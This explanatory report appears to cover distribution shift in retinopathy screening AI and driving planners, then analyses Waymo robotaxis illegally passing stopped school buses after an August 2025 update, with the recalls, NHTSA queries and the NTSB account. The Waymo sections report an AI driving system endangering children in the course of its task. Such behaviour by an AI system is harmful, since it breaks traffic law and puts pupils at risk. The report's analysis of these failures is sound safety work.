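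These totals can hide large differences between sites. The Hospitalist describes a US study in which 42.5% of photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics, which had a trained photographer. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) reports that 99.8% of 1,996 images were gradable in a Spanish screening programme that used one camera model and the same lighting throughout. Neither comparison separates the effect of photography from that of the patients, but both suggest that better equipment and training could prevent many refusals.

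A low refusal rate can also mean the system accepts images it should refuse. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested a system on 686 eyes at a public health centre in Moga, India. Human graders considered 50 eyes ungradable, 21 of which had cataracts, but the system refused only four. Its sensitivity was 78.9% for retinopathy that needed referral and 26.5% for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The study does not establish how many of the missed cases were due to poor images.

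Some newer studies still leave out patients the system could not grade. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), from a single outpatient department in Liberia, evaluated accuracy only for gradable cases. It therefore can't show what share of all patients with disease would get a correct result.

In England, the main drawback of handing cases over is the time it takes human graders. A 2025 evaluation, summarised in Retinal Physician, tested eight commercial systems on 201,438 routine screening visits in north-east London. All eight detected at least 95.8% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, and results varied little by age, sex or ethnicity. But they also flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people without retinopathy, depending on the system. If human graders check every flagged patient, the best system would remove about 1.7 million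 of England's 2.2 million yearly screenings from their queue, and the worst only 572,000.

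## Predicting road users' movements in new cities and weather

An automated car can't wait for a specialist, as an eye clinic can, and it can't stop or turn instantly, so its software must estimate where everyone else will be a few seconds later. In this task, called motion prediction, a model receives a map and the last few seconds of movement around the car, then forecasts where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will go. A planner uses these forecasts to choose the car's path. Developers usually record their training data in the few cities where their test cars drive, so every new city brings a distribution shift.

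### Measuring a forecast

The standard measure is the average displacement error (ADE), the distance between the predicted position $\hat{p}_t$ and the true position $p_t$, averaged over $T$ moments:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t\rVert$$

If a forecast is off by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres at three successive moments, its average displacement error (ADE) is 1 metre. Its final displacement error is the error at the last moment, 1.5 metres.

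A single predicted path is often not enough. Suppose half the cars at a T-junction turn left, half turn right, and none signal. The single path with the lowest average squared error lies midway between the two turns, so it runs straight ahead off the road. Models therefore predict several paths and give each a probability.

Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to a car turning left and 30% to it turning right, and the car turns right. The predicted right turn has an ADE of 0.5 metres and the predicted left turn has an ADE of 8 metres. The minimum ADE, which counts only the best path, is 0.5 metres. The weighted ADE is $0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 5.75$ metres. A low minimum ADE means one of the predicted paths was close to what happened, but a planner has to act before the outcome is clear, so it also needs good probabilities.

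### From Moscow to Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor

The vehicle part of the first *Shifts* dataset contains 600,000 ten-second scenes from Yandex's self-driving cars. A model gets the first five seconds and a detailed map, and predicts how the vehicles move in the next five. The training and in-domain scenes come from Moscow, without rain or snow. Malinin and colleagues used scenes from Skolkovo and Innopolis in Russia and Modiin in Israel for the shifted development set, and kept Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan, for the final evaluation. The shifted sets also include rain, sleet and snow, so the overall scores don't separate the effect of a new city from that of bad weather.

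They tested two kinds of model, each alone and as an ensemble of five. Behavioural cloning (BC) trains a network to reproduce the recorded movements. The deep imitative model (DIM) also learns from recordings, but tends to spread its predictions more widely. The table gives errors in metres on the evaluation set. R-AUC is the area under the error-retention curve, calculated using the weighted ADE on all scenes. The last column gives the AUROC for using the model's uncertainty to tell shifted scenes from Moscow scenes.

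| Model | Minimum ADE, Moscow | Minimum ADE, shifted | Weighted ADE, Moscow | Weighted ADE, shifted | R-AUC | AUROC for shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single BC | 0.83 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.41 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| BC ensemble | 0.78 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.30 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Single DIM | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.55 | 1.88 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| DIM ensemble | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.42 | 1.75 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

Errors rose by 21% to 31% under shift, depending on the model and the measure. DIM had the better minimum ADE, while BC had the better weighted ADE. Malinin and colleagues suggest that DIM's wider spread made it more likely to include one accurate path in difficult scenes but also led it to produce needlessly complicated paths in obvious ones.

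The uncertainty estimates identified bad forecasts fairly well. The BC ensemble had an average error of 1.08 metres over all scenes and an R-AUC of 0.26. Estimates that ranked the scenes at random would have given an R-AUC of about 0.54, half the average error. But the estimates were almost useless for recognising unfamiliar places, where movements aren't always harder to predict. Malinin and colleagues think noise in the data may be high everywhere, which would hide the effect of the shift.

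The dataset was also used in a public competition in 2021. According to Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge*, the development phase had 50 participants from 13 countries, and 17 teams and individuals continued to the evaluation. Alexei Postnikov of SBTeam won the motion prediction track. The machine translation track had no winner because no entry beat the organisers' baseline.

### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

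A later method is better at detecting the shift. A model's forecasting error would be an obvious warning sign, but a car can't measure it until the future has arrived. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, avoid the wait by testing the model on movements that have already happened:

1. They split the observed movement into an earlier and a later half.
2. A small added network predicts the later half from the earlier one, using the features of the original forecasting model, which stays unchanged.
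3. They calculate the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the inputs of the added network's last layer. The length of this gradient measures how strongly the network's internal numbers would have to change to fit what happened, and serves as the shift score.

On the *Shifts* data, this score had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.57 for the best earlier method and 0.51 for the size of the prediction loss itself.

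An AUROC of 0.71 is still too low for judging single scenes. If the scores of familiar and shifted scenes followed bell curves of equal width, an alarm with a 5% false alarm rate would detect only about 19% of shifted scenes. But a drive in a new city consists of many shifted scenes, so the alarm could use their average score. Averaging over 20 independent scenes would raise detection to about 97% at the same false alarm rate. Successive scenes on one drive resemble each other, so in practice the alarm would need more than 20 scenes to reach that rate of detection.

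De Vita and colleagues also removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data of another dataset, Argoverse, and tested whether the score could detect them. The AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.79, but the unfamiliar movements often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of the *Shifts* result. An alarm triggered by large gradients would have missed them. The researchers suspect the forecasting model had not finished learning after they removed so much of its data.

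### What differs between cities

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani et al., 2026) names three main differences between cities: road geometry, traffic rules, and how road users interact. A new junction layout is mostly covariate shift. Driving on the other side of the road, as with the American car in the UK, is concept shift unless the model's inputs include each lane's direction. Local habits, such as how drivers use horns and courtesy gestures, are harder to deal with because no map records them.

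Boston and Singapore differ in all of these ways, and public datasets cover both. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, trained the planner SparseDrive only on Boston data and ran it on recordings from three districts of Singapore. SparseDrive plans the car's path from camera images. Trajectory error here is the distance between that path and the one the human driver took, averaged over forecasts of one, two and three seconds. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would have hit something.

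| Place | Error before adaptation | Error after | Collision rate before | Collision rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The error roughly doubled. The test did not include a planner trained in Singapore for comparison, so some of the increase may come from harder streets.

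Distance from the human path is also a poor guide to danger. Fang and colleagues separately tested the Boston planner on the Singapore scenes with the strongest interactions between road users, which make up less than 5% of the test data there. Its distance from the human path was 0.84 metres, lower than in any of the three districts, but its collision rate was 1.15%, more than twice the rate in the worst district.

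### Adapting during the drive

The "after" columns show the effect of test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself while in use, without labelled data. Fang and colleagues change only 7,680 of SparseDrive's 86 million parameters, those that scale and shift signals inside the network. Adaptation tries to lower the entropy of the planner's object detections, which makes them less uncertain. The method keeps a change only if it reduces the gap between the car's actual position and the position the planner would have predicted from camera images taken a moment earlier. It also limits how far the parameters can move from their recent average.

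Tests of another planner, UniAD, on very noisy images show that neither quantity is enough alone. With the same limits in place, using only the position gap improved the path but raised the collision rate from 0.95% to 0.99%. Using both quantities lowered the rate to 0.72%.

Adaptation also helped in simulated bad weather. Adding artificial snow to the images raised UniAD's collision rate from 0.29% to 0.97%, and adaptation lowered it to 0.84%. Across six planners, adaptation recovered an average of 58% of the path accuracy lost in fog and 26% of that lost in snow. The fog average is less impressive than it looks because it gives a planner that had lost about a centimetre of accuracy as much weight as one that had lost 2.5 metres.

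The Singapore result probably overstates how much adaptation would help a car in service. A human drove the car in these recordings, so the position gap compares the planner with a driver who already knows the local roads. A self-driving car would compare its plans with its own driving, which could include the mistakes it needs to correct.

Fang and colleagues ran a small test in which the planners controlled a simulated car, with noisy images but no change of city. Adaptation improved the overall driving score for all five planners. One crashed on four of ten routes, down from seven, while two crashed as often as before. When several configurations were available, the researchers reported the one with the best score after adaptation, so the true gains may be smaller.

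### Learning a city from its map

Companies often prepare for a new city by recording human drivers there, which is slow and expensive. Wang and colleagues tested whether a map could replace these recordings. They first trained a model, called a policy, to choose a car's next movement from its current surroundings by imitating human drivers in 3,200 Boston scenarios. They then placed simulated cars on a map of Singapore, gave each a destination, and had copies of the policy drive them. Besides the map, the method needs only rough facts about the new city, such as speed limits and traffic density.

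Reinforcement learning improved the policy by making actions more likely if they led to higher rewards. A car gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. With these rewards alone, the cars could have learned effective but strange ways to drive. To discourage this, training also penalized the policy for assigning low probability to actions that were likely under the Boston policy.

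| Policy, tested in Singapore | Reached destination | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42% | 0.68 |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 55% | 0.70 |
| Boston policy after practice on the Singapore map | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |
| Recorded human paths, converted to the policy's set of movements | 88% | 0.81 |

The realism score compares speeds, distances and other features with those of human drivers in Singapore. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% of scenarios to 0.9%, and failures that involved a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

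The policy improved much less in Singapore when it practised on Boston's roads instead of Singapore's, so the local map mattered and not just the extra practice. A policy that learned on the Singapore map without first imitating humans reached nearly all its destinations but drove less realistically. Adding 3,200 recordings of human drivers in Singapore improved results only modestly beyond map practice.

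In the main test, though, copies of the same policy drove every moving car. They shared the same habits, so they may have avoided one another more easily than they would avoid human drivers in Singapore. The simulator also supplied the positions of nearby vehicles directly, so the policy didn't rely on cameras that could miss them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that local driving culture is hard to capture with a map, and that incomplete maps leave out situations such as kerbside parking.

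### The shift that a policy causes itself

A driving policy can meet unfamiliar situations even on the streets where it was trained. Human drivers mostly stay near the middle of their lane, so recordings contain few examples of a car that has drifted half a metre to the side. If a small steering error puts the car there, the policy's next action is more likely to be wrong, which may take the car further from the situations in the training data. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery of this problem to a 1988 autonomous vehicle project, and its formal treatment to a 2011 paper by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell.

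The classical result is that mistakes can grow with the square of the driving time. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it remains in familiar situations, and drives for $T$ steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and every later action is wrong too. A first mistake at step $t$ then leads to $T-t+1$ wrong actions. Since the chance of a first mistake at any given step is at most $\varepsilon$, the expected number of wrong actions is at most

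$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

Suppose a driving policy takes ten actions per second, with a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each. If its first mistake led to unfamiliar situations where it kept making mistakes, it would average about 5 wrong actions in ten seconds and 20 in twenty seconds. If it always returned to familiar situations immediately, it would average 0.1 and 0.2.

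Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), trains the policy on the situations that its own driving leads to. The policy drives, an expert gives the correct action for each situation it reached, and the developers add these examples to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. If the trained policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in the situations it reaches, and each mistake takes at most $u$ steps to correct, then the expected number of steps spent recovering during a drive of $T$ steps is at most about $u\,\varepsilon\,T$. This bound grows only in proportion to the driving time, but it is of little use when $u$ is large, such as when a car has already slid into oncoming traffic.

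Canevaro and colleagues point out that DAgger is impractical for large collections of recordings because the original drivers are no longer available to ask. An alternative is reinforcement learning in a simulator, where trying different actions also trains the policy to recover from bad ones.

### New cities and noisy controls

Measuring this effect requires a closed-loop test, in which the planner's actions move the simulated car and so determine what it encounters next. Canevaro and colleagues tested five planners developed on nuPlan, a dataset from US cities and Singapore, in 1,182 scenarios from San Francisco and four German cities. Many of these scenarios had far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan does. In a separate test, the researchers disturbed the car's acceleration and steering.

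The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, progress, traffic rules and comfort. A serious violation reduces it to zero. Progress is measured relative to that of the human driver in the recording. In all results below, the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

| Planner | Method | nuPlan cities | nuPlan cities, strong drift | New cities | No at-fault collision, new cities | Progress, new cities |
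|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 89% | 50% |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 86% | 36% |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 92.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 | 89% | 39% |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 52.9 | 37.5 | 79% | 49% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 89% | 83% |

Four of the five planners scored within about four points of each other in the nuPlan cities, so an ordinary test would hardly have distinguished them. In the new cities, CaRL scored more than 24 points higher than any other planner. Canevaro and colleagues conclude that imitation-based planners tend to fail more dangerously than rule-based ones, which tend to fail cautiously. The collision figures only partly support this, because PLUTO avoided collisions about as often as the rule-based planner. Most of the difference in scores came from how much progress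 the planners made. Even the best planner caused a collision in more than a tenth of the scenarios.

The disturbances were either random jitter, independent at every step, or drift that lasted about half a second at a time, like a gust of crosswind. At the same noise setting, the drift was typically only about half as large as the jitter, but it did more damage. PlanTF's score fell to 52.0 with strong jitter and to 42.7 with strong drift. Drift would be expected to do more damage if errors build up, since independent errors partly cancel out.

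CaRL's results are encouraging for reinforcement learning, but it was the only reinforcement-learning planner in the test. It was also trained on rewards for progress, safety and comfort, which resemble the benchmark's score. Canevaro and colleagues say it is still unknown how much the rewards, the closed-loop training and the policy's flexibility each contributed to the results.

### Paired routes

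A new city changes many things at once. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) isolates single changes using 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. The routes in each pair share the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a construction site without its warning sign.

The success rates of seven learned planners fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the ordinary routes. The table shows the four strongest and a rule-based planner.

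| Planner | Input | Success, ordinary routes | Success, changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Camera and laser scanner (LiDAR) | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D | Rules, exact information from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Poor vision can't be the whole explanation, because PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object and still lost almost a third of its successes. The individual failures seem to come from learned shortcuts. PlanT 2.0 passed every construction site that had traffic cones and failed at every one without them, even though the large warning sign was still there. TransFuser++ scored zero when the warning sign was missing. All four learned planners in the table failed completely when a wall blocked the road,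 in most cases with a picture of a road on it. This included TransFuser++, even though its laser scanner measures distance and is not affected by a printed image.

The learned planners did better when the right response was familiar. They usually slowed down for an unusual object ahead and mostly ignored harmless objects beside the road. Their largest losses came when the right response was rare in training, such as waiting behind people walking along the lane. SimLingo collided in 87% of those scenarios.

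Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the rule-based planner's rules to handle these very scenarios, because they use it to check that each route is solvable, so its near-perfect result isn't evidence that rules generalise better. In *Shift & Drift*, where nobody had written rules for crowded German streets, the rule-based planner lost almost half its score. Rules seem to work well only in situations their writers foresaw, and training data has a similar limitation.

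### From test scores to real roads

Recordings of real traffic can make a planner look safer than it is, because a recording made from a car has blind spots. If the simulated car leaves the original path, it may drive through a place where a pedestrian was standing out of view, and the simulator will register no collision. Canevaro and colleagues avoided this by using drone recordings, which show the whole street from above.

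Recorded road users also can't react to the planner. When Canevaro and colleagues let the other cars respond through a simple car-following rule, PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 36.7 to 63.0. The score of the recorded human drivers fell from 90.7 to 71.6, because they repeated their recorded movements among cars that now behaved differently. nuPlan's default scoring limits penalised normal behaviour in crowded streets, so the researchers relaxed several of them. Under the default limits, the human drivers would have scored only about 65 even in their original traffic.

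A fully artificial simulator lets researchers run tests that would be dangerous on real roads and change one thing at a time. But its images and traffic are less realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. They regard robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads.

Neither kind of test can give a crash rate, because researchers choose scenarios for their difficulty rather than in proportion to how often they occur. TransFuser++ failed on 39% of the changed routes. At that rate, a car that met such situations 100 times per million kilometres would fail 39 times, and one that met them 1,000 times would fail 390 times. Researchers need data from real fleets to estimate how often these situations occur.

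## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, runs a fleet large enough to reveal rare failures. In autumn 2025, its driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo traced the problem to one of its software updates.

When an American school bus stops, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. Two federal agencies became involved. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, which are formal corrections of safety defects and may be software updates. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates incidents and makes nonbinding recommendations.

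### From the August release to the recall

The software release, dated 20 August 2025 and deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the first known event occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Police issued no citation, and Waymo found the event by monitoring its fleet.

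On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street next to a stopped bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, drove around the front of the bus near students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. The two descriptions differ enough that they may concern separate events. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the media and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

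In October, Waymo's engineers found out why its cars were passing stopped buses more often. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The cars received the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November.

The Austin school district's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, counts 19 violations since the school year began. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates weren't working. But because the rollout took until 17 November, some of the five violations may have involved cars still running the old software.

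The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed to ask whether Waymo would pause service at those times and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The recall required no service visits because Waymo owned all the vehicles and had finished updating them three weeks before the filing.

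### How the cars came to drive on

Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking "priority vehicles", a group that includes public buses and school buses. These features were older than the August release, but Waymo reports that they caused this behaviour only after it. The sequence was as follows:

1. A car stops, or starts to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights.
2. The new prediction software estimates what the vehicles around it intend to do.
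3. From that estimate, the system concludes that the car may be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The older feature makes the car move out of the way, so it drives past the bus before the lights have stopped flashing.

Waymo has not published the calculations behind these steps, but a simplified example shows how a rule can fail even though nobody has changed it. Suppose a car drives on to clear the way whenever it estimates a probability above 50% that a bus is trying to pull out. The old predictor gives buses that are loading children a probability of 5% to 30%, so the rule never applies to them. The new predictor is more accurate on average but gives a few of those buses 60%, so the car now drives on in those cases.

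The fix gave staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on priority over avoiding an obstruction. In the example, the predictor could still give a loading bus 60%, but the car would stay where it was.

### Distribution shift or software regression?

The fault can be understood as a distribution shift inside the car. Let $x$ be the street scene, and let $z = g(x)$ be the predictor's output, which a later component uses to choose an action. Replacing $g$ with a new predictor changes $P(z)$ even if the streets, and therefore $P(x)$, stay the same. The later component then receives different inputs, as a diagnostic model does when a hospital changes scanners.

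The update can also cause concept shift. In the example, an output of 60% used to mean that a bus was pulling out and the car should make room. After the update, the same output sometimes comes from a bus that is loading children, in which case the car should stay still.

The failure could instead be an ordinary software regression, meaning a change that breaks something that used to work. On this reading, the law and the buses were the same as before, and Waymo's release testing missed that some cars no longer waited.

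Both readings fit the recall filing, but they suggest different tests. If the problem is distribution shift, engineers should run recorded drives through the old and new predictors, compare the outputs, and retest every component that uses those outputs. They should examine school bus scenes separately because such scenes are rare. But a new predictor is supposed to produce different outputs, so many of the differences will be harmless or even improvements.

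If the problem is a regression, Waymo needs a fixed set of school bus scenarios and a rule that blocks any release in which a car moves too early. This approach is simpler because the law defines the correct behaviour and the test doesn't depend on how the predictor works. But the scenarios cover only situations that someone thought to include, and they can miss rare failures. Software that drives on in one of every 1,000 encounters would pass a test of 200 varied encounters 82% of the time. Engineers would need about 3,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

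The fixed test seems the better first defence against a known hazard such as a school bus, while comparing predictor outputs is more useful for finding interactions that nobody anticipated.

Either reading also limits what a company can conclude from its past mileage. Waymo's software had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that if the failures were new, we can learn little from the earlier miles because different software drove them. Even if most of the software stays the same between releases, the unchanged parts can still fail when their inputs change, as the feature for priority vehicles did.

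Waymo attributes the failures to the release, but few school buses run in summer, so even an old fault would have become more visible in September. Comparing the number of failures per encounter before and after the release would test Waymo's explanation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which would provide the encounter counts needed for that comparison.

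### Counting the violations

The number of recorded violations in Austin kept rising after the fix. School district police had cited Waymo 20 times by 1 December (FOX Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*), and the district had confirmed 24 violations by mid-January (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

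Atlanta's public schools recorded six incidents. Video that The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) obtained shows cars crossing a double yellow line to get around a bus in at least three. In the others, the car slowed or briefly stopped and then continued. Waymo says none of the incidents in either city led to a collision.

In its recall filing, Waymo links only 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin's police alone had issued 20 by 1 December. Some of the difference may come from later incidents, but the cars may also have passed buses for more than one reason. In that case, fixing the defect could not have stopped all of the violations.

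The counts also depend on how violations are detected. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, while Koopman notes that the Atlanta reports relied on people who happened to see a car break the law. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents, although Waymo operates there too. Waymo's cars may have committed fewer violations there, or nobody may have recorded them.

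In early December, the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said two or three more violations followed. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). This suggests that Waymo was also checking whether its cars recognised the signals on every kind of bus. If they didn't, that would be a conventional covariate shift, unlike the problem in the recall.

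### Better or worse than human drivers?

Waymo has defended its record by comparing its cars with human drivers. In January 2026, it told Reuters that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and that it was confident they did so more safely than human drivers (Shepardson, 2026). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* also quotes Waymo's claim of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. But a low crash rate across all driving doesn't show how often the cars illegally pass a school bus.

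Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the district installed the cameras. That is roughly 194 a week over about 36 weeks of school. Waymo's cars averaged 1.5 a week in autumn 2025, or 0.8% of the total.

Waymo's cars therefore did better than the average driver if they accounted for more than 0.8% of all encounters with stopped school buses in Austin, and worse if they accounted for less. Koopman's rough estimate is that Waymo was perhaps ten times worse, which would imply a share of about 0.08%. Robotaxis spend much more of the day on the road than private cars do, but Waymo had only about 3,000 vehicles spread over several cities, so 0.8% of Austin's encounters seems high.

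In December 2025, Waymo claimed that the fix had made its cars better than human drivers. Austin's count rose by five between 20 November and mid-January, a period with about six weeks of school. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have to account for more than 0.4% of encounters to do better than the average driver. Waymo has published neither its number of encounters in Austin nor a comparable rate for human drivers.

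Koopman adds that a person who broke this law dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Waymo's software drives as far in a week as several thousand people combined. But one faulty release can affect every car in the fleet at once.

Waymo believed the fix was sufficient, so it saw no need to suspend service at school times. Meeting the district's demand would have kept Waymo's cars off Austin's roads for more than eight hours each school day. Koopman mentions less drastic options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using the apps that track school buses to keep the cars away from them. Either would have reduced the risk while Waymo checked whether the fix worked.

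### The wrong answer on 12 January

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a Waymo robotaxi that stopped for a school bus, requested human assistance and received a wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in clear weather, the bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no divider.

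An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people advise driverless cars from a distance. Another car passed the bus, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

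The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, despite School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). But the sequence of events in the preliminary account differs from the one in the recall filing. Nothing in the account suggests that the car moved because its software had classified it as blocking the bus. The November fix may therefore have worked as designed and still been unable to prevent this failure.

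The car deferred as intended, stopping and asking for help before going further, but the agent gave the wrong answer. Many of the uncertainty tests described earlier would count this case as a success because they treat every human answer as correct.

A person's answer is better treated as further evidence. Suppose the car's own sensors indicate a 90% chance that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

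$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.02}{0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.10 \times 0.98} \approx 16\%.$$

That is far too high to justify driving past a bus that may be loading children. A second "No" from another agent would lower it to about 0.4%, but only if the two agents' mistakes were independent. If both looked at the same unclear video, the second answer would add much less. The car and the first agent can also make the same mistake, because glare that hides the lights from the car's cameras may hide them from an agent watching the same images.

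The passing cars may also have made it look as if the bus was not loading, but they were poor evidence of that because drivers illegally pass Austin's school buses thousands of times a year. The NTSB's account gives the order of events but not the agent's reason for that answer.

The car also could have waited for the bus to fold in its stop arms instead of acting on the answer, since it had already stopped and was carrying nobody. Waiting would have caused less trouble than declining to answer did at the Thai eye clinics, where it could mean a day's journey for a patient. Waymo could allow a single agent to order a stop but require stronger evidence to end one. Some cars would then wait too long behind parked buses or buses with faulty lights, and might block other traffic. Waymo would have to weigh that inconvenience against the danger to a child.

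Five weeks earlier, in an information request of 3 December, NHTSA had told Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance and the criteria by which the software or an agent could decide to pass a stopped school bus.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether an earlier recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, nearly three-quarters of the vehicles the company owns (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the agency will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents.

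The document opening the recall query, RQ26006, states that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026) notes that the total is confidential. A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

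The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in broad use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the period afterwards may have been much longer. If there were three incidents a week before the fix and one a week over 30 later weeks of school, 27 would have come before it and 30 after, even though the weekly rate had fallen by two-thirds. Judging the fix requires the number of incidents per encounter, which NHTSA has not published.

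Austin's figures are also inconclusive about whether Waymo's robotaxis improved. At the autumn rate of 1.5 violations a week, six weeks of school would have added about nine, but the district's count rose by five. If the underlying rate had not improved, there would still have been about a 12% chance of five or fewer violations.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no school bus citations since March. If that is right, the lack of citations is better evidence of progress. At the autumn rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations over 20 weeks of school, so zero citations would be very unlikely unless the cars had improved or the district had stopped citing them. But a violation doesn't always lead to a citation, and the first known event in Waymo's recall filing didn't lead to one.

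Both statements can be true, because most of the incidents after the recall fix may have happened before March. If so, later changes to the software or to remote assistance may have done more than the fix to stop them. To find out, NHTSA would need to match each incident to the car's software version and to any advice from a remote agent. It asked Waymo for both in December 2025.

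## Waymo's crash record and its recalls on freeways

Waymo publishes how far its cars drive and how often they crash, but it has not published how often they meet a stopped school bus. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares how many crashes they had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

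| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers, expected | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

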